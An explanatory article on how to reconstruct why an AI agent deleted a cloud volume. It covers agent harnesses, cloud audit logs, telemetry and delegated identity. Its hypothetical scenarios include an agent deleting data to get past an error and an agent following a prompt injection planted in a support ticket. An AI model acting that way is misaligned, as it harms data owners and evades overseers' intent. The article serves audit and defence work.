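# Explaining why an AI agent made a cloud API call, and the records this requires

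## From a request to a cloud action: what there is to explain

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can choose actions and carry them out through tools. Companies use agents for tasks such as writing and deploying software, and much of that work involves a cloud account, which contains the servers, disks and databases that a company rents from a provider. The company manages these resources by sending requests to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. Each request is an API call. A cloud action is an API call that reads or changes a resource in the account.

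The provider keeps an audit log, written outside the agent, that records which identity made each call and when. When the identity belonged to a human administrator, an investigator could ask that person why they made the call. An investigator can ask an agent too, but its answer is more generated text and may not match what produced the call.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells an agent to cut storage spending in a test account. At 14:32:07 the agent deletes vol-A, a volume (a virtual disk that servers in the account can attach). The next morning a colleague wants the data back and wants to know why it was deleted.

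### The loop, step by step

The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a good example because its harness code is public and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains it piece by piece. Other frameworks use much the same cycle, which Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documentation summarizes as calling the model, checking whether the output requests a tool, running the tool, and calling the model again with the result.

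A run begins when a person or another program sends an instruction. The chat or ticketing system that carries the instruction can record it with its sender and the time, and the harness can record it when it arrives.

The harness then builds the context, which is all the text the model receives before it chooses an action. The engineer's sentence is a small part of it. Codex precedes that sentence with a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses its shell tool can reach), rules on when to ask for permission, any developer instructions from a configuration file, user instructions gathered from several places, and a note of the current directory. The request also includes model-specific instructions and a list of the available tools. OpenAI's server turns all of this into the final prompt. It sets the order of the opening items and supplies the content of the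 system message, which has the highest priority. The harness can therefore record everything it sent, but only the provider can record the exact prompt the model received.

The model generates text from that prompt. Either the text is a message to the user, which ends the turn, or it contains a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments. Many models first write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem before answering or acting. Codex receives a readable summary of the reasoning from OpenAI, plus an encrypted version that OpenAI's server can decrypt. Bolin explains that for customers who have opted into "zero data retention", OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data. In that case, an investigator who wanted more than the summary would need the customer to have saved the encrypted version and to share it, and would need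 OpenAI to decrypt it.

At this stage vol-A still exists. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* stresses that the model only emits the request and never runs anything. In the simplest form of the handover, as the software developer Simon Willison describes it, the prompt lists the available functions and the format for requesting one. The harness then finds the request in the model's reply, probably with a text-matching pattern, and executes it. For vol-A, the request might name the shell tool and pass it a command that deletes the volume. The harness can log the request before running it. Codex attaches an identifier to each tool call and repeats it on the result, so a reader can match them later. If the harness or a human approver refuses a call, the harness can record the refusal, but the cloud provider will have no entry because no request reached it.

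The command needs a credential, which is a secret or signed token that ties the API call to an identity and its permissions. The system that issued the credential can record who received it and when it expires. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, warns that when an agent logs in as a person, its actions become indistinguishable from that person's in every audit log. The colleague looking for vol-A would then have to establish that an agent deleted it before asking why.

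The cloud provider then checks the permissions, deletes the volume and writes an entry in its audit log. The result goes back to the harness, which appends it to the context and queries the model again. The harness or its instrumentation keeps a record of these model calls, tool calls and results, called the agent trace.

In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so a saved copy of the latest prompt also contains the history of the run until the conversation is compacted. Compaction is needed because a model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call, and an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the accumulated input with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and unreadable to the customer. Suppose the agent read a support ticket at 14:05 and the harness compacted the conversation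 at 14:20. By 14:32:07, the ticket's wording may be gone from the context while some of its content remains in the encrypted item. Unless the harness saved the earlier input separately, nobody could tell from the later prompt what the ticket had contributed.

### Three explanations of one deletion

At least three accounts fit the deletion of vol-A.

The simplest explanation is that the agent looked through the account's volumes, found that no server was using vol-A and that it cost money every month, and deleted it as an idle expense. In that case, the agent did what the engineer asked, even if its judgement was wrong.

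The agent may instead have opened a support ticket while looking for information about the account and acted on a comment there that vol-A should be deleted. A colleague may have written that comment in good faith a year ago, or an outsider may have planted it.

Alternatively, the agent may have deleted vol-A to get past an error. A cleanup command kept failing with an error that mentioned vol-A, and deleting the volume stopped the error and let the task proceed. In that case, neither the volume's cost nor its usefulness affected the choice.

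The audit log entry and the tool call could be identical in all three cases. The cases differ earlier, in what the model had in its context and how much each piece of it affected the call. An agent trace showing that the agent never opened the ticket would rule out the second account. If the trace shows that it did, all three remain possible, because a model can have a sentence in its context and still act as it would have without it. More than one account can also be partly right. For example, the comment may have drawn the agent's attention to a volume that it would have found idle anyway, in which case a single reason would be too simple an explanation.

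### What "the agent's goal" can mean

People who ask what an agent was trying to do may mean any of four things, and the vol-A case shows how they differ.

The *assigned task* is what a person or system asked the agent to do, here to cut storage spending. The task only partly explains any particular call. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents working from broad instructions can try several unpredictable paths to a goal and may delete entire datasets on the way.

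The *stated rationale* is the reason the agent gives for an action, in its reasoning or afterwards. A model can write that it chose to delete vol-A because the volume was idle, even if the ticket comment tipped the output towards deletion. Experiments are needed to determine the faithfulness of written reasoning, meaning how far it reports the real factors.

An *inferred objective* is the goal an observer infers from the agent's behaviour. Someone who sees the agent delete four idle volumes in a minute will conclude that it was removing unused resources, and will be wrong if the agent deleted each one to try to get past the same error.

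The last thing to explain is the *operational objective*, the goal actually guiding the agent when it made a particular call. It can shift from saving money to clearing an error and back within a few calls, even though the task the engineer assigned stays the same.

The colleague with the missing data usually wants to know the operational objective, which is also the hardest of the four to record. The ticketing system or the harness can store the task, the agent trace can include the rationale, and an investigator can write down an inference. But a language model has no labelled field containing its current goal, so anyone who wants to know the operational objective has to estimate it from the other material. There may not always be a single goal to find, since several pressures in the context may have combined to produce the call, none of them sufficient alone.

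### What turns on the answer

The engineer can restore vol-A from a backup without knowing why the agent deleted it, but what else to check depends on the reason. If the agent misjudged idleness, the engineer should check the other volumes it deleted under the same test and give the agent a better test. If a ticket comment steered the agent, the other volumes may be fine, and the concern is any other text it reads from people with no authority over the cloud account. If the agent was clearing an error, a better idleness test would not prevent this, and the engineer should instead change the agent's permissions or how the harness handles failed commands.

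Who is responsible also depends on why the agent made the call. An engineer who gave a vague instruction, a colleague who left a careless comment and a vendor whose agent deletes anything that blocks its task are responsible for different things. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions argue that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when agents fail, and that this requires clearly separating human intent from agent execution.

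Official definitions have also begun to depend on why an agent acted. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. If the agent deleted vol-A to get past an error, and broke a policy in doing so, the deletion could qualify. If an attacker planted the ticket comment, the agent was following the attacker's instructions, and the event belongs under ordinary cybersecurity.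 If the colleague wrote the comment with good intentions, the event doesn't fit either category well. The same disk is deleted at the same second in all three cases, and the audit log doesn't record the cause, which is needed to classify the event.

The planted comment is a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a NIST report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to the report, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection. That makes sense for vol-A, where a valid identity used a permission it had. The report also notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Rerunning the agent is therefore a weaker check than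 rerunning ordinary software.

### NIST's question about intent

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security solutions with industry, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE described a possible project on agent identity and invited comments until 2 April. Under auditing and non-repudiation (making sure that a party cannot later deny an action), it asked commenters how to ensure that agents "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Under authorisation, it asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The paper proposes no answer to either question.

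The paper also does not define "intent", and the difficulty of the question depends heavily on the definition. If intent means the stated rationale, engineers could do most of the job with existing tools, by having the harness write the agent's stated reason to a log that the agent cannot edit and sign each entry. The signature would prove that nobody had changed the sentence "vol-A was idle" since 14:32:07, but not that the agent deleted the volume because it was idle. If intent means the operational objective, someone has to verify that the stated reason caused the call, which no signature scheme does. The paper's own list of interests raises fewer such problems. It covers linking actions to an agent's identity, making actions and outcomes visible, and tracking where prompts and input data came from. Tracking inputs would at least help to establish whether the ticket was among them.

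NIST received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. On 27 October it published ten design tenets. They include keeping a tamper-evident trail of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter, and separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples will come later. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) Ryan Galluzzo, one of the concept paper's four authors, told an industry conference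 that standards are normally much more mature by the time the centre starts this kind of work.

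## What cloud audit logs and agent traces record

NIST asked how agents could log both their actions and their intent. Cloud providers have logged the actions for years. Suppose vol-A was in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, where the audit log is CloudTrail. The colleague who wants the data back can search CloudTrail for the volume's ID to list recent API calls that involved it. The AWS support article *How do I use CloudTrail to search for actions* uses a deleted volume as its example and shows the full log entry, which AWS calls an event.

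### The deletion, field by field

An agent normally accesses AWS through a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. Taking on the role starts a session with a name and temporary credentials. The table below follows AWS's sample event, with invented values for vol-A. EC2 is the AWS service for virtual servers and their disks.

| Field | Value for vol-A | Question it answers |
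|---|---|---|
| `userIdentity.type` | `AssumedRole` | What kind of identity made the call? |
| `userIdentity.arn` | role `storage-agent`, session `run-4471` | Which role was it, and which session? |
| `creationDate` (in `sessionContext`) | 13:58:40 | When did AWS issue the credentials? |
| `eventTime` | 14:32:07 | When did the call finish? |
| `eventSource` | `ec2.amazonaws.com` | Which service received it? |
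| `eventName` | `DeleteVolume` | What did the caller ask for? |
| `requestParameters` | volume ID: vol-A | Which resource was it for? |
| `awsRegion` | `us-east-1` | In which AWS region? |
| `sourceIPAddress` | address of the harness's server | Where on the network did it come from? |
| `userAgent` | `aws-cli/...` | Which client program sent it? |
| `responseElements` | `_return: true` | Did it succeed? |
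| `requestID` | an ID from EC2 | Exactly which request was this? |
| `eventID` | an ID from CloudTrail | Exactly which log entry is this? |

The `userAgent` field names the client software, not an AI agent, so an agent that runs the AWS command-line tool in its shell produces the same value as an engineer who types the command on the same machine. The event time comes from the AWS host that handled the call, according to AWS's reference for the event format, *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. The harness timestamps its own entries using a different clock, and the two clocks may differ slightly.

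The session name depends on the harness, because whoever assumes the role supplies the name, as AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains. The name then appears in the events from that session. A developer can have the harness use the current run's number as the name, as in the table. A fixed name such as `agent` is equally valid, but an investigator learns much less from it.

AWS also documents several optional identity fields. An administrator can require a `sourceIdentity`, which names the original user and stays attached to calls made under the role. If the harness runs inside an AWS service such as Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, `inScopeOf` can identify the function that received the credentials. If an outside vendor acts in the account through AWS's temporary delegated access, `invokedByDelegate` contains the vendor's account number. These fields could help the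 colleague establish whose agent deleted vol-A, but not why.

The format reference defines 31 top-level fields, none of which is for the caller's reason or goal. `serviceEventDetails` can include what triggered an event, but only for events that an AWS service generated, and the agent's deletion was an ordinary API call. `addendum` has an entry called `reason`, but it explains why CloudTrail delivered an event late or had to correct it.

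Customers can also set up an event data store, a searchable archive of events, to include the conditions that AWS evaluated when it authorised the call and the tags on the resources involved. But AWS notes that events related to deleted resources have no resource tags, so if someone had tagged vol-A "keep until audit", the record of its deletion would not show the tag.

### The same event under all three explanations

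All three explanations end in the same `DeleteVolume` request for vol-A under the `storage-agent` role, and CloudTrail's record is based only on what reached EC2. Every row of the table could therefore be identical in all three cases, except for the two IDs, which AWS generates each time and which don't indicate the cause.

The events around the deletion may differ depending on why the agent deleted the volume. An agent looking for idle volumes probably listed the account's volumes first, which would leave read-only events from the same session. An agent stuck on an error may have left a series of failed calls, each with an error code and message, followed by the deletion and then a successful call. That pattern would make the error explanation more likely, but it appears only if the failing command was itself a call to AWS. CloudTrail doesn't record a script failing on the harness's own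 server or an agent reading a ticket in a system outside AWS.

Even a clear pattern is weak evidence, because a single run could easily include a listing of volumes, some failed calls and a visit to the ticketing system, regardless of which of them influenced the deletion.

### Three records with different switches

To get closer to the cause, an investigator needs records of the model's inputs and outputs. AWS customers can keep two kinds of these records alongside CloudTrail. AWS describes them as complementary pipelines that capture different data and customers enable in different ways, and it advises that most production systems need both.

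| Record | Default state | Contents | Values for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail | On from the creation of the account, for calls such as `DeleteVolume` | Who called, what they asked for, when, and the result | Request ID, session name, resource ID |
| Model invocation logging | Off | Full input and output of supported model calls | The model call's own request ID |
| Agent telemetry | Absent until a developer adds it to the harness | Model calls and tool calls, with timings; their text only if someone opts in | Conversation ID, tool call ID |

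A customer can look up a recent deletion in CloudTrail without any setup. The searchable history goes back only 90 days, so a customer who wants an ongoing record has to create a "trail", which copies events to storage.

Model invocation logging is a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call language models from various companies. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that, once a customer turns the feature on, it collects the full request, the full response and metadata for supported calls in one account and region. For vol-A, the log would include the input that the harness sent just before the model asked for the deletion. That input is the best evidence of whether the model was given the ticket comment.

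AWS leaves this logging off by default, and turning it on the next morning would not recover the input from 14:32. It also covers only models that the customer calls through Bedrock, so it would record nothing if the harness queried OpenAI's server directly.

Privacy measures can also remove information from the record. AWS recommends planning for personal data from the start and redacting it before it reaches the logs. This is sensible for a company whose support tickets contain customer names, but the log then no longer contains exactly what the model received. An investigator who later reruns the model from the saved input will be giving it slightly different text.

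Bedrock's log records a tool call as text that the model generated. The agent trace, also called agent telemetry, can also show that the harness ran the call, how long it took and what it returned.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

A common format for agent traces comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their own operation. A trace in this format is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with its name, start time, end time and a set of named attributes. Standard names let monitoring tools from different companies read the same trace. OpenTelemetry publishes separate naming rules for generative AI, which cover model calls, tool calls and agent runs.

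As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* assigns each attribute a requirement level. The span for a model call must include the type of operation and the provider's name. It must also include the conversation ID when it is available and the random seed if the request included one, which helps anyone who wants to run the model again later. The rules recommend including the response ID, the model that actually answered, the temperature setting and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

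For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's rules recommend recording the tool's name and, if available, the call's ID. The arguments and result are "opt-in", meaning they are recorded only if someone asks for them. The model's input and output messages, the system instructions and the list of tools are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry tells developers of instrumentation not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large, but to offer a way to turn capture on.

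With those defaults, the trace of the vol-A run might show that a model call at 14:32:04 used 41,000 input tokens and that a tool named `shell` ran at 14:32:06 without an error. It would not include the command or the name vol-A. The trace could include a `finish_reasons` attribute, but that records only why the model stopped generating text. An investigator with only this trace would know less about the deletion than one with only CloudTrail.

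With content recording turned on, the investigator can read the command and search the input of every model call for the ticket comment. The record also shows where in the conversation the comment appeared, because OpenTelemetry requires messages to be in the order the model received them. A missing comment does not by itself rule out the ticket, because OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to filter or shorten input messages, which may have removed the comment.

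For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the recommended approach is to store the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it on the span. The rules do not yet define a common format for these references and have only a "TODO" note in its place. Each company therefore has to devise its own way of linking a span to the matching prompt, and an outside investigator has to learn that method first.

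Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of spans. OpenTelemetry advises that custom code for uploading prompts should run whether or not the system keeps the span. A company could therefore have the prompt for the deletion but no span to attach it to, which would complicate an investigation.

The conventions remain unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 reworked how traces store chat history and renamed the provider attribute. Later releases added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools on outside servers, and an entry for reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository, leaving only a notice at the old address (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*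 (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository labelled them as in development and had no official release.

OpenTelemetry advises that instrumentation on version 1.36 or earlier keep producing its old format until the user opts in to the new one, so new traces as well as old ones may use the old names. Two harnesses in the same company can therefore write different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will silently miss the runs that use the other.

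### Joining the records

Even if the company had switched on all three records, with full text, they would be separate files, and the investigator would still have to show that a particular model output led to a particular deletion.

Request IDs alone don't link the deletion to the model's reply that asked for it. The harness connects the two API calls. It called Bedrock and received the model's reply, then ran a command that called EC2, which deleted the volume. Each call has its own request ID, and neither ID appears in the record of the other call.

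In an exact join, the investigator links records without guessing, by matching IDs that one system generated for one operation. The model's reply contains a tool call with an ID, and the span for the tool execution contains the same ID, so the span belongs to that reply. When EC2 carries out the deletion, it returns a request ID, and the harness saves it on that span. The CloudTrail event for vol-A contains the same request ID. AWS recommends this kind of matching for the identifiers that some services return in their responses.

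The weak point is getting the harness to save the request ID. OpenTelemetry's attributes for a tool call don't include a cloud provider's request ID, so a developer has to add an attribute for it or instrument the AWS client library separately. The AWS command-line tool normally prints nothing when it deletes a volume, so an agent working through a shell won't have the ID in its tool result either. One shell command can also loop over fifty volumes, in which case the harness needs to save fifty IDs for a single tool call.

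Without the request ID, the usual fallback is to match on session and time by finding the tool call that ran under this role just before 14:32:07. This generally works when one agent is doing one task.

It can fail as soon as two tasks run at once. Say that the harness uses the fixed session name `agent` for everything. One run has the task of cutting storage costs. In another, a different engineer has asked an agent to clear up after a failed deployment. Both agents run a script called `cleanup.sh`, which works out for itself which volumes to delete. The records look like this:

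| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:05 | Trace of the storage task | `shell` runs `cleanup.sh` |
| 14:32:06 | Trace of the deployment task | `shell` runs `cleanup.sh` |
| 14:32:07 | CloudTrail, session `agent` | `DeleteVolume`, vol-A |
| 14:32:07 | CloudTrail, session `agent` | `DeleteVolume`, vol-B |
| 14:32:09 | Both traces | `shell` finishes without an error |

Either task could have deleted vol-A, and the order of the log entries doesn't help identify which one did. AWS warns that CloudTrail log files are in no specific order, and the timestamps in its sample are only precise to the second. An investigator who picks the wrong run will read the wrong context, and may well find something there that looks like a reason to delete a volume. I think this is worse than finding no match, because someone with no explanation at least has reason to keep looking.

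Some simpler fixes remove most of the ambiguity. If the command includes the ID vol-A, that ID is enough to match the event to its task, unless both tasks named the same volume. A `sourceIdentity` distinguishes the two engineers' tasks, but not two tasks from the same engineer. The most useful fix for the effort is probably a new session name for each run, such as `run-4471`, which the developer sets with one argument when the harness assumes the role. Every event can then be matched to a run, and within a run the time and volume ID are usually enough to identify the command.

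### Agents that AWS runs or hosts tools for

When AWS supplies the agent, it also decides where the records go. The AWS FinOps Agent, a preview product for managing cloud spending, does work similar to the task in the vol-A case. *Monitoring and observability*, AWS's documentation for the product, states that the agent's internal reasoning, tool calls and conversation content go to its "internal journal system", not to CloudTrail.

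When a user starts a conversation or task in the web application, CloudTrail logs the call under a role shared by all web users, with the individual user's ID as the `sourceIdentity`. When the agent calls another AWS service, for example to fetch cost data, CloudTrail logs that as standard API activity under the agent's role, with the same `sourceIdentity`. This requires the customer to grant a permission in the role's trust policy. An investigator can then filter for all the activity that one user initiated.

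CloudTrail also logs the calls a user makes to accept or reject a request from the agent. This is useful because the provider's log normally doesn't include refusals.

Only the journal contains what the user typed and what the model wrote in response. AWS does not describe the journal's format on that page, or how a customer could export it. Because `sourceIdentity` identifies a user, two tasks that one user runs at the same time raise the same problem as `cleanup.sh`.

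AWS runs the AWS MCP Server so that customers' own agents can call AWS through MCP. In AWS's sample CloudTrail event for this server, the request parameters are an exact copy of those the agent's harness sent, and the event also includes an MCP session ID. An investigator can therefore check the harness's record of part of the tool call against a log kept outside the harness. The event does not include the context that led to the call.

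CloudTrail drops the prefix from tool names, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the agent's software becomes `retrieve_skill` in the log, and an investigator who searches for the full name will find nothing. The sample event is also in the "data" category, which CloudTrail ordinarily omits unless the customer asks for it. However, according to AWS's page, the server's activity appears in the standard event history, so a customer who plans to rely on these events should check that CloudTrail is recording them.

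Calls through this MCP server also carry a marker, `CalledViaAWSMCP`. AWS's workshop exercise *CloudTrail* has users search for it to tell agent-driven actions from human ones. The marker is good evidence that a call came through the server, but a call without it may still have come from an agent, because an agent that runs the command-line tool in a shell bypasses the server.

### Google Cloud and Snowflake

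Google Cloud's audit logs have much the same scope as CloudTrail. *Agent Platform audit logging information*, Google Cloud's page on audit logs for its platform for building and running agents, says the logs are meant to help customers answer "Who did what, where, and when?" Admin Activity logs record changes to configuration, and customers cannot turn them off. Data Access logs record reads of configuration, and reads and writes of the customer's own data. They are off by default, except those for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

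Creating, updating or deleting a stored memory counts as Admin Activity, so Google always logs it. Retrieving a memory counts as Data Access, as do asking a model for a prediction, running code in a sandbox and adding an event to an agent's session. Suppose that the vol-A agent ran on Google's platform, saved a note that unattached disks are safe to delete, and retrieved it a week later, just before the deletion. The default logs would show that a memory was created, but not that the agent retrieved it.

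Enabling Data Access logs would record those steps, although an entry for a retrieval or a prediction might not include the text involved. The investigator also needs permission to read the logs. Google Cloud notes that someone with only the basic Logs Viewer role cannot see Data Access logs in the default storage location. That person might wrongly conclude that nobody had enabled them.

Snowflake, a company that hosts data for analysis, has gone further in identifying agents. Since August 2026, its access history has included a column for the agents that accessed data on a user's behalf, according to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026). The column lists each agent's type, ID and name, in order from the agent nearest the data to the one at the top of the chain. If one agent hands work to another, an investigator can see the whole chain in a single row. The column gives more detail about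 Snowflake's own agents than about outside agents, which have the type `EXTERNAL_AGENT` and an empty ID and name.

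## Recording who authorised the task and for what purpose

Snowflake's new column can show which agents handled a piece of data, but not what anyone asked them to do. The colleague who lost vol-A needs to know who gave the agent its task and what the task was. Both facts exist before the agent makes its first call, so a company can record them without knowing how the model reached its decision. The difficulty is getting them from the chat window where the engineer typed the request into the log entry for the deletion.

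### How a person's authority reaches the call

Suppose the engineer's name is Dana. The simplest arrangement is for the harness to run everyone's tasks under a shared service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software. CloudTrail would then show that the `storage-agent` role deleted vol-A, without naming Dana. Some companies instead give the agent an employee's login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that both workarounds destroy attribution, and that the borrowed login is worse because the entry would look as if Dana had deleted the volume herself.

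An assumed role with a source identity records the person and the agent separately. AWS (2021) introduced this field so that administrators would not have to piece together several CloudTrail entries, sometimes from several accounts, to find the person behind a role. When the harness assumes the `storage-agent` role, it supplies `dana` as the source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change that value afterwards, even through role chaining, in which an agent uses one role to assume another. Alibaba Cloud, which has the same feature, notes that the session name can change at each step of a chain, so by the end it may no longer identify the person who started it.

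The source identity recorded for a session can be wrong from the start, even though nobody can change it later. According to AWS's *sourceIdentity* reference, it is set by whoever calls `AssumeRole`, the request that starts the session. An administrator can use the role's trust policy (the rules on who may take on the role) to require a source identity and, in AWS's example, to make users enter their own user name. That works well when each person takes on the role directly. But an agent's harness takes on the role for many people, so the caller is the same each time and AWS cannot check whether the harness has supplied the right name. If a bug leaves the previous user's name in place, the log will attribute everything the agent does in the session to that user.

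With a signed token, the harness no longer makes this choice. In the example in AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an employee logs in and receives a token signed by the login system. The agent passes the token to AWS, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the issuer and the application it was meant for. AWS then copies tags from the token into the session. The agent's code cannot change the tags in the token without invalidating the signature. But the tag in the example is the employee's department, and the sample code uses the session name `agent-user-session` for everyone. A company that copied the code unchanged would have a reliable record of the department, but the session name would identify neither the person nor the run.

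The third arrangement is on-behalf-of token exchange, which uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program limited access to a service. An authorisation server issues access tokens, which the program presents to the service. Dana logs in, and the agent sends her token to the authorisation server, which returns a new token that works only for the target service. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (AWS, 2026) describes the new token as carrying both the user's identity and the agent's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, puts the person in a field named `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, so the service can log both.

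EC2 requires AWS's own credentials, so the agent cannot send it this token directly. The exchange would help with vol-A if the company ran its own small volume service that accepted the token and then called EC2 under the service's role. The table uses invented values.

| Arrangement | CloudTrail's entry for vol-A | Where Dana's name is |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | role `storage-agent`, session `agent` | Only in the chat or ticketing system |
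| Role with source identity | role `storage-agent`, session `run-4471`, source identity `dana` | In the entry, as the harness supplied it |
| On-behalf-of exchange | role `volume-service` | In the volume service's log, next to the agent's name |

The exchange produces the most trustworthy pair of names, but it doesn't link them directly to the deletion. To connect them to the CloudTrail entry, the volume service would have to pass on Dana's name as a source identity or save EC2's request ID.

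### The attribution gap

Even with `dana` in the entry, the colleague may not be able to tell why the agent made the call. Dana may have given the agent three tasks that day, or none if a scheduled job she set up last year started the run. An attribution gap exists when a call is properly authenticated but nobody can tie it to a task that a person authorised.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on this problem. It points out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent was allowed to make it for a particular person or task. It argues that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, keep the action within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

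The review also separates the path of authority from the path of information. For vol-A, authority passes from Dana to the company that set up the agent, then to the agent, which uses it at EC2. Information reaches the agent from Dana's request, the list of volumes and perhaps the support ticket. If an outsider planted the ticket comment, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Because the outsider is on the path of information but not the path of authority, even a perfect record of who delegated what to whom would look the same with or without the planted comment.

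Closing the gap requires a record of the request and an identifier that links it to the call. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF draft from May, that conventional logs capture events such as "payment executed" without linking them to what the user wanted or approved. They propose that the user's software record the prompt or approval, that the agent record its decisions and any work it handed on, and that the service record the request as it arrived, all with a shared trace identifier. They argue that an agent's records of itself are not enough to prove to an outsider that an event happened if someone later denies it.

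Their design also allows for authorisation to change during a run. If Dana at first let the agent only list volumes, then allowed deletions at 14:20, the change would get its own record. An investigator who saw only the permissions in force the next morning could easily be wrong about what the agent was allowed to do before 14:20.

### Attaching a purpose to the call

An investigator with a trace identifier has to look in another system to find out what the task was. A company can also include a statement of purpose in the call or in the permission that allows it. That statement's usefulness depends on who writes it and whether anything checks it against the action.

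The simplest option is for the harness to put a task number in the session name, such as `task-88-run-4471`. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* explains that a trust policy can require a session name. But AWS doesn't look up task 88 or check whether deleting a volume would serve it.

A task number in a session tag can be more reliable if the company's login or ticketing system puts it in a signed token, as AWS's example does with the department. AWS can also compare a tag with the resource, so that in the example an employee in Sales can read only the database records filed under Sales. A similar rule could limit task 88 to volumes that belong to Dana's project. This would stop the agent from deleting another team's volume, but if vol-A belonged to the project, the rule would allow the agent to delete it for any reason.

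A caller can explain a Google Cloud request in words by sending the `X-Goog-Request-Reason` header with it. A proposed code change on GitHub, *Add support to include a request_reason*, would let software fill in this header. The reason is probably recorded in the `requestMetadata` object of Google Cloud's *AuditLog* format, because that object contains the request's attributes, such as its time. Before relying on the header, a company should send a test call with a known reason and look for it in its own logs.

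Google documents this more clearly for the Cloud Healthcare API, its service for medical data. According to Google Cloud, a caller can give each request its own ID and add metadata in custom headers, and the service stores the metadata in the audit log. A harness could include the task number in that metadata.

The caller writes all of these values, so they may be false even though they appear in an audit log. The caller also fills in the authority under which it claims to act, and Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit* warns that there is no guarantee the caller was allowed to use that authority. A request reason deserves the same caution. Its meaning also depends on which part of the agent supplies the text. If the harness copies Dana's instruction into the field, the log contains the assigned task. If the model composes the text, for example "removing idle volume", the log contains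 the model's stated rationale, which will look more official there than it did in the agent trace.

A grant is a permission that an authorisation server issues and records outside the agent. It can be specific enough for a service to check a call against it. An ordinary access token might let the agent delete any volume, but a grant limited to named arguments could let it delete only vol-A, and the service would refuse the same token for vol-B. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens that work like this inside a service. The issuer adds details such as the amount of a payment, and the token is not valid for a different amount. The authorisation server sets the limits, ideally from what a person approved, and the service enforces them.

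Engineers have not settled how to do this for agents. In September 2026, participants on an IETF mailing list were still discussing how to bind authorised calls to the specific arguments of a tool call. Under *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an IETF draft from March, the user confirms a proposal for what the agent may do, and the resulting token can include a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the user's original prompt. An investigator can use the hash to check that a saved prompt is the original, but cannot recover the prompt from it, so the company must keep the prompt as well.

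Naming the arguments in advance also poses a practical problem. Dana asked for lower storage costs because she did not know which volumes to delete. A grant that names vol-A can exist only after the agent has picked that volume, so someone would have to approve every deletion. A grant for "any unattached volume in the test account" avoids this but lets the agent choose which of those volumes to delete.

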